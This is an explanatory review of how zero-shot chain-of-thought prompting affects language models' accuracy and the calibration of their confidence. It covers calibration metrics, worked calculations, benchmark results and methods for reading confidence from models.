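# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting and the calibration of language-model answers

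## Calibration and how it is measured

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting instructs a language model to reason step by step before it answers, without giving it worked examples. Most people use it to get more right answers, but reasoning may also change how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and published results differ. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, found that seven models grew more confident when they reasoned first, and that their confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that models trained to reason at length state confidence that tracks their accuracy better than ordinary models' confidence does.

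A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The user supplies the starting text, called the prompt. If the prompt is a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the model can output a letter at once (direct answering) or write out some reasoning, the chain of thought, before the letter (reasoning-first answering). The model computes the letter's probability from all the text before it, so in reasoning-first answering that probability depends on the model's own reasoning as well as on the question. Researchers take a model's confidence from such probabilities, from a number or phrase that the model writes, or from the agreement among repeated answers. The measures below work for any of these.

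### Perfect calibration and overconfidence

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the ideal as a condition on probabilities:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. No finite test can check this exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and few answers share the same one. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, and a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, where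 confidence is higher than accuracy, and points above it show underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a few answers.

An accurate model is not necessarily well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the large network was more accurate but substantially overconfident. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of image models are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

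A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and gets 70% of them right. This model is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, the tendency of right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can also have good discrimination without being calibrated, which is why most studies report more than one score.

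### Expected calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

For $N$ answers, let $c_i$ be the confidence of answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

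Here M is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin m, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The best possible ECE is zero. Some studies also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any single bin. ECE does not show the direction of the gap, so *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

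The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score squares the difference between confidence and outcome, and lower scores are better. Because of the squaring, honest reporting gives the lowest expected score. If an answer has a true chance t of being right, the expected penalty for reporting confidence c is $t(1-c)^2 + (1-t)c^2$, which simplifies to $(c-t)^2 + t(1-t)$. Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals t. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Expected calibration error (ECE) lacks this property, since a model can bring its ECE to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

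AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{confidence of a random right answer} > \text{confidence of a random wrong answer})$$

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so halving all of them does not change AUROC.

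ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score to compare 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A guesser who picks among four options at random and reports 25% each time scores 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse than that. The study's headline finding is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, which rests on very little: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, right 82.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 both score 0.103 to three decimal places. The study's one human volunteer illustrates the point better, with a Brier score of 0.105 on only 70.5% right answers.

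### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 26 | 14 | 0.65 | 0 |

With one bin for each level, ECE is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.09.

For the Brier score, each of the 48 right answers at 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025, and each of the 12 wrong ones adds 0.95² = 0.9025. At 0.65, each right answer adds 0.35² = 0.1225, and each wrong one adds 0.65² = 0.4225. The total is 0.12 + 10.83 + 3.185 + 5.915 = 20.05, and dividing by 100 gives a score of about 0.20. The 12 wrong answers at 0.95 account for more than half of the total.

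AUROC compares each of the 74 right answers with each of the 26 wrong ones, which makes 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 × 14 = 672 pairs. The two tie in 48 × 12 + 26 × 14 = 940 pairs, and each tie counts as half, which adds 470. AUROC is (672 + 470) / 1,924, or about 0.59.

An ECE of 0.09 looks modest, but the whole error sits in the group of answers that a user would trust most. The Brier score is worse than it looks too. Had the model attached its overall accuracy, 0.74, to every answer, it would have scored 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192, slightly better than 0.2005. A standard breakdown of the Brier score shows why:

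$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{reliability} - \text{resolution}$$

Uncertainty is accuracy times one minus accuracy, here 0.1924. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.60 × 0.15² = 0.0135, and lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, 0.60 × 0.06² + 0.40 × 0.09² = 0.0054. The model's confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones slightly, but its overconfidence raises the Brier score more than this sorting lowers it.

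In real data, the same breakdown can overturn a judgement based on ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. Agreement among repeated answers had a worse ECE than stated confidence, but it had about twice the resolution and the lowest Brier score, 0.1465. Stated confidence, even after recalibration, had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall accuracy. In nine of the ten experimental conditions, it never rose above 0.50.

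### How a gain in accuracy can pass for self-knowledge

Reasoning before answering often raises accuracy, which complicates comparisons of confidence with and without it. If a model always reports 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the gap between its confidence and accuracy shrinks from 35 percentage points to 5, even though its reported confidence hasn't changed.

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
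|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

ECE falls to a seventh of its former value and the Brier score to about a quarter. The lower ECE means that a user who takes "95%" at face value is now less badly misled. But AUROC has not improved, so the model's confidence scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that the effect does not need constant confidence. Suppose that a model has average confidence $\mu_1$ on right answers and $\mu_0$ on wrong ones, that its accuracy is a, and that it is overconfident in every bin. ECE is then average confidence minus accuracy:

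$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

If a model's confidence averages 0.9 on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones, its ECE is 0.26 at 60% accuracy and 0.08 at 80%. Real models never differ in accuracy alone, so this calculation shows only that higher accuracy can lower ECE by itself. The effect appears to be large. Across 40 comparisons, each between two models or two reasoning settings on one dataset, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE.

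One remedy is the same-answer comparison. The researcher asks the model every question twice, once for a direct answer and once for a reasoning-first answer, and keeps only the questions on which the two answers agree, so accuracy is equal. If the model is overconfident throughout, any difference in ECE is a difference in average confidence. Any difference in AUROC comes from a change in how confidence ranks the same right and wrong answers. Fu and colleagues ran this comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Over all questions, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy and lowered its ECE from 0.13 to 0.11. On the questions with matching answers, reasoning made calibration slightly worse, raising ECE from 0.07 to 0.09.

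The control excludes every question on which reasoning changed the answer, and those are the questions on which reasoning had the most effect. The remaining questions are probably easier, which would explain why both of GPT-4o's ECE figures are lower on them. The same-answer comparison is therefore useful for testing whether reasoning changes confidence in a given answer, but judging how far to trust a deployed model also requires the figures for all questions.

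Yang and colleagues use looser versions of the idea that also work for two different models. In one, they keep only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, even if the wrong answers differ; this retained a median of 78% of the questions. In another, they keep every question but reweight right and wrong answers until the two accuracies match. For the constant-confidence model above at 90% accuracy, this would count each right answer as two-thirds of an answer and each wrong one as four, and ECE would return to 0.35. In a third control, both models score the same pool of candidate answers. At least one of the three controls reversed the raw ECE ranking in about 72% of 120 comparisons, including many comparisons between the thinking and non-thinking modes of one model. Some of the reversals are fragile. When the researchers resampled their data, the median probability that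 a reversal held up was 92%, so half of them were less secure than that.

A simpler way to avoid the problem is to choose tasks on which reasoning barely helps. Yoon and colleagues included two sets of factual questions for this reason. Answering them depends on whether the model has learned the facts, so accuracy is similar with and without long reasoning.

AUROC avoids the problem in the constant-confidence example, but a high value does not prove self-knowledge, because a model may only have learned which kinds of question are hard. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested for this with saved versions of a model from different points in its training. They selected questions that one version answers correctly and another incorrectly, so that question difficulty could not explain the difference. For one 8-billion-parameter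 model on quiz questions, confidence from repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set and 0.760 on the selected questions. Much of the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones remained, but some of it had evidently come from recognizing hard questions.

### Why figures from different papers may not match

Two papers can report ECEs for the same model that aren't comparable, most often because they use different numbers of bins. Suppose that 50 answers have confidence 0.82 and 45 of them are right, while another 50 have confidence 0.88 and 40 of them are right. With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups are separated at 0.85 and each has a gap of 0.08, so ECE is 0.08. Using too few bins lets opposite errors cancel in this way, while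 using too many leaves only a few answers in each bin, so that gaps arise by chance.

Models' confidence tends to fall within a narrow range, which makes the choice of bins matter more. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that when most answers fall into the last few bins, those bins carry nearly all the weight, and describes bins with equal numbers of answers as a less biased alternative. Stated confidence is especially concentrated. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that the three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of each of six models' responses, leaving most bins on the scale almost empty.

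*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that the ECE of a LLaMA-3 model on questions in languages other than English stayed between 22.83% and 23.27% for anything from 10 to 25 bins. The number of bins hardly matters when the gap is that wide, but it does matter when a paper's argument depends on a difference of one or two points.

The formula also varies. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes the error within each bin as squared, while most papers use the absolute gap. In the worked example, absolute gaps give 0.09 and squared gaps give 0.0135. The paper reports Brier scores only after rescaling the confidence values to fit the data. Its "AUC" is the area under a curve that shows accuracy as the model answers a growing share of the questions, most confident first. Unlike AUROC, this area rises with accuracy even if the confidence values don't change.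 For the model that always attaches 95%, it would be about 0.6 at 60% accuracy and 0.9 at 90%, while AUROC would stay at 0.5.

Brier scores come in two versions. The formula given above covers only the chosen answer and runs from 0 to 1, while the multi-class version adds up the squared errors over all the options and runs from 0 to 2. A guesser who gives each of four options 25% scores 0.1875 on the two-class version and 0.75 on the multi-class one. Papers do not always specify which version they use, but the breakdown of the Brier score can show it. Fu and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.51 and an ECE of 0.11 for the direct answers of one small LLaMA model. In the two-class version, uncertainty cannot exceed 0.25 and reliability cannot exceed the ECE, so the score could be at most about 0.36, and the reported figure must be multi-class. Yoon and colleagues' two-class scores, such as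 0.176 for an ordinary model on trivia questions, therefore do not show that their models are three times better than the LLaMA model. Comparisons within one paper, with one formula and one set of questions, are much safer than comparisons between papers.

### Acting on confidence

People measure calibration because they want to act on confidence. Guo and colleagues give the example of automated diagnosis, in which a doctor should take over when the system's confidence is low. A system can also abstain from a doubtful question, pass it to a stronger model, or use more computation on it.

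The worked example shows how miscalibration affects such a rule. Suppose that having a person check an answer costs 1 unit and always catches a mistake, and that a missed mistake costs 10. An unchecked answer with a chance p of being right has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p), so checking is worthwhile whenever p is below 0.9. The rule sends the 40 answers at 0.65 to a person and lets the 60 answers at 0.95 through. If the 0.95 were accurate, those 60 would be expected to contain 3 mistakes. They actually contain 12, which cost 120 units, while checking all 60 would have cost 60. If the model had reported its true accuracy of 80% for this group, the rule would have sent them to a person.

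Discrimination matters most when the number of checks is fixed. If a reviewer has time to check 40 of the 100 answers, the 40 with the lowest confidence contain 14 of the 26 mistakes, while a random 40 would contain about 10. At an AUROC of 0.59, checking the least confident answers first therefore catches about four more mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems right when a rule uses the confidence value itself, but too harsh when a reviewer only needs to choose which answers to check first.

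Both qualities matter more when no person reads the output. Programs built on language models increasingly act on their own, and an overconfident mistake at one step becomes an input to the next. Even so, developers seldom publish the relevant figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety scores but no measure of calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included one. Evidence on how reasoning affects confidence therefore comes largely from outside researchers, who can measure only the signals that developers make available.

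## The zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt and its effect on accuracy

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting grew out of an earlier method that relied on worked examples. In few-shot prompting, the user places several solved examples before the question, and the model continues the pattern. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight examples in which a short worked solution came before each answer. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution shows 5 + 6 = 11 before the answer. With these examples in its prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), solved 56.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, compared with 17.9% when the examples gave only the answers.

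Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning itself caused the gain in accuracy. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, it had extra computation but no intermediate results, and its accuracy was about the same as when it answered directly. The same was true when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. The gain therefore seems to come from meaningful text that the model can use when it computes the answer.

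Such examples take work to write, and a set written for one kind of task may not suit another. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and used the same sentence, "Let's think step by step," for every task.

### The two-stage procedure

The first stage produces the reasoning. It puts the question into the template "Q: [X]. A: Let's think step by step.", where [X] stands for the question. Because the sentence comes after "A:", it reads as the opening of an answer, and the model carries on from there. The second stage joins this first prompt x′, the reasoning z and an answer trigger a, and the model completes the combined text with an answer ŷ:

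$$x' \rightarrow z \qquad\qquad x' + z + a \rightarrow \hat{y}$$

The trigger depends on the type of answer. For questions with five options it is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and for arithmetic it is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A short program then takes the first capital letter or the first number from the completion, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. For direct answering, Kojima and colleagues put a similar trigger straight after the question.

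One multiple-choice question asks for the capacity of a tank that measures 8 m × 6 m × 2.5 m. The options are 120 litres (A), 1,200 litres (B), 12,000 litres (C), 120,000 litres (D) and none of these (E). In the first stage, the model multiplies the sides to get 120 cubic metres and converts this to 120,000 litres, at 1,000 litres per cubic metre, but does not yet name an option. The second stage adds the trigger, the model outputs D, and the parser keeps that letter, which is correct.

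The model has a probability for each letter when it outputs D, but Kojima and colleagues did not report them. They took the most probable token at every step and recorded only whether the parsed answer was right, so their paper reports accuracy but not calibration.

### Results with the models of 2022

Most of the experiments used text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Kojima and colleagues ran them with the triggers described above and again with a general one ("The answer is" or "Therefore, the answer is"). The table shows accuracy in percent on seven of the twelve tests.

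| Test | Direct, specific trigger | Reasoning first, specific trigger | Direct, general trigger | Reasoning first, general trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra, multiple choice) | 22.4 | 33.5 | 22.4 | 31.9 |
| AddSub (simple sums) | 72.2 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 74.7 |
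| Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up?) | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several facts) | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |

Reasoning greatly improves accuracy on multi-step arithmetic with either trigger, but not on simple sums or everyday knowledge. On StrategyQA, it appears to add 42 points with the specific trigger but lowers accuracy by 2 points with the general one. Direct prompting with the specific trigger scored only 12.7%, which can hardly reflect what the model knew, since guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right. More likely, the model often continued the sentence with something other than yes or no, so the parser found no answer to count. The same fault seems to have lowered the direct score on Coin Flip, but reasoning still adds 34 points there with the general trigger.

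The written reasoning shows some of what went wrong. On a CommonsenseQA question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room, that a child's room is in a house, and that the answer was therefore "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which the model had chosen when it answered directly. Sometimes it did not settle on one option. Asked what is necessary for getting in shape, it ended with "B, C, and D", from which the parser would take B, the right answer. In arithmetic, it sometimes continued past the solution. It correctly calculated a restaurant bill of $35 for seven adults, then added the eight children, who ate free, and answered $43.

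The wording of the sentence made a large difference to accuracy. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 versions on MultiArith, and "Let's think step by step." scored highest, at 78.7%. "First," reached 77.3%, "Let's think" 57.5%, and "The answer is after the proof." 45.7%. Sentences that discouraged reasoning or had nothing to do with it, such as "Don't think. Just feel." and "Abrakadabra!", scored between 9.3% and 18.8%, close to or below the 17.7% for direct answering. The top score may be slightly inflated because the researchers compared the wordings on the same test, but the gain on GSM8K shows that the effect is not confined to MultiArith.

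Small models gained almost nothing from the chain-of-thought prompt. On GSM8K, it raised PaLM's accuracy from 2.1% to 2.4% with 8 billion parameters, from 7.0% to 10.5% with 62 billion, and from 12.5% to 43.0% with 540 billion. A majority vote over 40 chains raised the last figure to 70.1%. Wei and colleagues had likewise found gains only at around 100 billion parameters. Size was probably not the whole explanation, because the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached 19.0% on MultiArith with the prompt, far below text-davinci-002, whose instruction training differed.

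That threshold no longer holds. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* that chain-of-thought prompting raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the falling size requirement to a better understanding of the models and to fine-tuning them for chains of thought.

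### Which tasks gain from reasoning

Later work confirmed that chain-of-thought prompting helps more with calculation than with other kinds of question. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, screened 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. Researchers may be more likely to publish comparisons in which a method works, but Sprague and colleagues' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern.

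MMLU, the test that Fu and colleagues used for their same-answer comparison, mixes both kinds of question. As much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, and because it may appear only in the response, it cannot fully identify in advance which questions will benefit.

To find out why calculation gains most, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. The model first turned a problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. They then compared three ways of getting an answer from the plan: having the model answer directly, having it work through the plan step by step, and passing the plan to a program that could run it. On many tests, the plan alone accounted for only a small part of the gain. Working through the steps added more, and running the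 plan as a program was usually the most accurate. Reasoning seems to help mainly by letting the model write down and use intermediate results, which matters less for a question about everyday objects.

Chain-of-thought prompting also improves accuracy on some tasks outside mathematics and logic. In Sprague and colleagues' tests on knowledge, commonsense and looser reasoning, 59 of 182 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, although 26 of these were on MMLU and its harder successor. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports accuracy for five small models on four tasks. All five gained between 7 and 12 points on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, which can require the model to recall a player's sport and then match it to the event described. On social questions, four of the five did slightly worse. The review by Sprague and colleagues also lists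 asking models to state their confidence, a task directly relevant to calibration, among the few non-mathematical tasks on which reasoning helped.

Because the effect on accuracy differs by task, a gain in accuracy is most likely to distort a comparison of ECE on arithmetic, and much less likely to do so on commonsense questions. Where reasoning lowers accuracy, the distortion is in the opposite direction, and an overconfident model becomes more overconfident unless its confidence falls too.

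Several recent studies found such losses. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on health records, case reports and online consultations. Step-by-step prompting lowered the average score of each of 82 models, including GPT-4o, which lost 3.5 points. None of the other 13 models gained more than 2.2 points. In the four models examined more closely, the loss was largest where the reasoning was longest. The difficulty of the items does not fully explain this, because scores for direct answers fell much less across the same items. Losses were smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the medical concepts in the record.

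*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that reasoning made little difference to results on perception tasks with images, or made them worse. In *QuantumBench* (2025), a test of quantum science, the zero-shot instruction improved the results of many of ten ordinary models, but generally only a little.

A loss of accuracy can come from the format of a model's answers rather than its reasoning. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) reports that seven of nine models lost between 8.8 and 37.2 points on a multiple-choice legal test when they reasoned first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19.2 points. The suggested explanation is that the seven models lost track of the answer format while reasoning. On a second legal task, one model gained 43.8 points because its direct answers often could not be parsed. Both results repeat the StrategyQA problem of 2022, and a confidence score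 calculated from such answers would also be misleading.

### Worked examples in newer models

In 2022, worked examples improved accuracy more than the zero-shot prompt did if they suited the task. With eight such examples, text-davinci-002 scored 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, compared with 78.7% and 40.7% with the zero-shot prompt. With examples from CommonsenseQA, it scored only 27.0% on MultiArith.

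Worked examples have largely lost this advantage with newer models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that part of it came from a scoring error. Their prompt told the model to put its final answer in a marked box, but common scoring programs took the last number in the response. Once the researchers corrected this, zero-shot prompting matched or beat prompting with eight worked examples in most comparisons on GSM8K and MATH, a harder test. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" usually reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the models made little use of that text. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B, and very small ones, still improved with examples.

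Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, show how much the scoring method can matter. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% on GSM8K when a program looked for the answer in the example's format. The same solutions scored 86.9% when the researchers prompted the model to extract its final number. Their main results, again in percent on GSM8K, compare three kinds of prompt:

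| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with worked examples from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Mathstral, a model trained specifically for mathematics, scored about ten points lower with human-written examples than with the question alone. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the drop to having to imitate an unfamiliar style and format. Examples the models wrote themselves worked better, and for Qwen and Llama they slightly outperformed the zero-shot chain-of-thought sentence.

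### Models that reason without being asked

The sentence added only 2.3 points for Mathstral and Qwen, but Mathstral typically writes out a step-by-step solution when given only the question, so its baseline already includes reasoning and the small gain doesn't measure how much reasoning helps. Llama gained 14.1 points, and in one example that Pushkin and colleagues print, it gave a wrong answer first and then tried to justify it. Sprague and colleagues instead compared reasoning with prompts that told the model to answer immediately, and found gains on GSM8K as large as 66.9 points. An instruction to answer immediately may therefore change a current model's behaviour more than an instruction to think. Researchers who compare confidence with and without reasoning have to check that the "direct" answers come before any reasoning, as Sprague and colleagues did by tracking where in each response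 the answer appeared.

Reasoning models have learned through extensive training to do what earlier models did only when prompted, according to the survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025). The evidence is mixed on whether the 2022 sentence still improves their accuracy. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), Ge, Liu and colleagues added it to mathematics problems for seven open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose in 28 of 42 combinations of model and test, fell in seven and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model went from 42.3% to 75.6% on MATH, while its 8-billion-parameter model fell from 36.7% to 3.3% on the 2024 AIME, a competition with few questions.

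The baselines in that study look doubtful. Without the sentence, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.3% on MATH, well above the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Ge and colleagues also found many responses with fewer than 30 tokens of thinking, so in some cases the sentence may only have restarted reasoning that the set-up had suppressed. The large gains are therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model in normal use needs the sentence. On Wu and colleagues' clinical tasks, step-by-step prompting slightly lowered the scores of two stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 by 2.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.6.

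Developers now offer settings that control how much a model reasons. *Exstill* (2026) notes that the strongest open models think by default, and that OpenAI's reasoning models accept effort levels from "none" to "max". Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, but the model produced roughly two and a half times as many output tokens.

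Those tokens add time and expense. A direct answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, whereas a chain of thought may take a few hundred tokens in an ordinary model and thousands in a reasoning model. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. In an example from *Stop Overthinking*, DeepSeek-R1 took 42 seconds to answer whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give direct answering as much computation as chain of thought, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts. By that standard, the extra computation is hard to justify for the 0.7-point average gain outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic.

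Even where written reasoning helps, some of it may be unnecessary. Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated a model's internal state once, just before it began a short answer, in a direction calculated separately for each question. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy to 85%, compared with 69% for chain-of-thought prompting, and used about a tenth as many tokens. The method is not yet a practical replacement, because the researchers needed the correct answers to find the directions. But the result suggests that a model can often reach the right answer without writing out all the steps.

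## How confidence is read from a model, with and without reasoning

Researchers read a model's confidence in four main ways, which can give very different results for the same answer. Written reasoning does not affect them all in the same way.

### Answer-token probability

For a multiple-choice question, the researcher records the probability the model gave to the letter it outputs. If the model outputs B with a probability of 0.6, its confidence is 0.6. This method needs only one response, but the developer has to make the token probabilities available. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) pointed out that commercial models such as GPT-4 returned only text. Fu and colleagues later read the token probabilities from GPT-4o.

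Both prompts call for the answer letter in a fixed format, so that a program can find it and look up its probability. The direct prompt calls for only the letter, while the reasoning prompt requires at least three steps first. Each prompt also contains one solved example, about the average speed of a car, so the reasoning prompt is not strictly zero-shot.

This reading is the probability that the model outputs a particular token next, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that the two matched well for the largest models tested when the prompt listed the options with letters. But this format divides probability only among the listed options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter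 model chose that option too rarely.

Open-ended answers are harder to read, because they usually have several tokens. The probability of an answer y with L tokens is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Multiplying the probabilities of three tokens at 0.9 each gives 0.73, so a longer answer looks less certain because of its length. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, also use perplexity, which reduces this effect by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens. Wording remains a problem, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability of a single answer between them. A false sentence can also consist entirely of likely words, as in Xiong and colleagues' example, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

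### The probability of "True"

Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers. The model first answers the question. A new prompt then repeats the question, adds the proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False, and the probability of "(A)" is the confidence. Welch and colleagues ask for "yes" or "no" instead and rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1:

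$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Reading confidence this way normally requires token probabilities too, but a researcher without them can ask the question repeatedly and count how often each reply appears, as Tian and colleagues did.

The result estimates the chance that a particular answer is correct, however the model worded it. The method also works for long answers, such as the whole written solutions that the models judged on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test. With no examples in the prompt, however, the probability of "True" was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. Adding solved examples improved its calibration.

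Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. In one prompt about the third president of the United States, the list reads Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson, Washington, and the question is whether Monroe is right. The model can then use the disagreement among its answers, as agreement confidence does. The benefit was smaller for long solutions in mathematics and programming.

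### Stated confidence

Stated confidence can be read from the model's text alone. The model writes a percentage or a phrase such as "likely", either with its answer or in a second turn, after the user asks how sure it is. Both versions can include reasoning. In Tian and colleagues' two-turn version with a chain of thought, the reasoning is still in the conversation when the model states its confidence.

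Xiong and colleagues also tried putting the question and answer into a fresh session, an idea based on how people often find others' mistakes more easily than their own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a related effect from a 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in which instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the user supplied it. A fresh session may therefore lower a model's confidence even though it adds no evidence about the answer.

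The number is supposed to be the chance that the answer is right, but nothing ties it to the token probabilities. A model can write "70%" after an answer to which it gave a probability of 0.99. What the number should estimate also depends on when the model writes it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define two quantities, where x is the question, z the chain of thought and a the answer:

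$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) \quad \text{before reasoning}, \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid x, z, a) \quad \text{after the answer}$$

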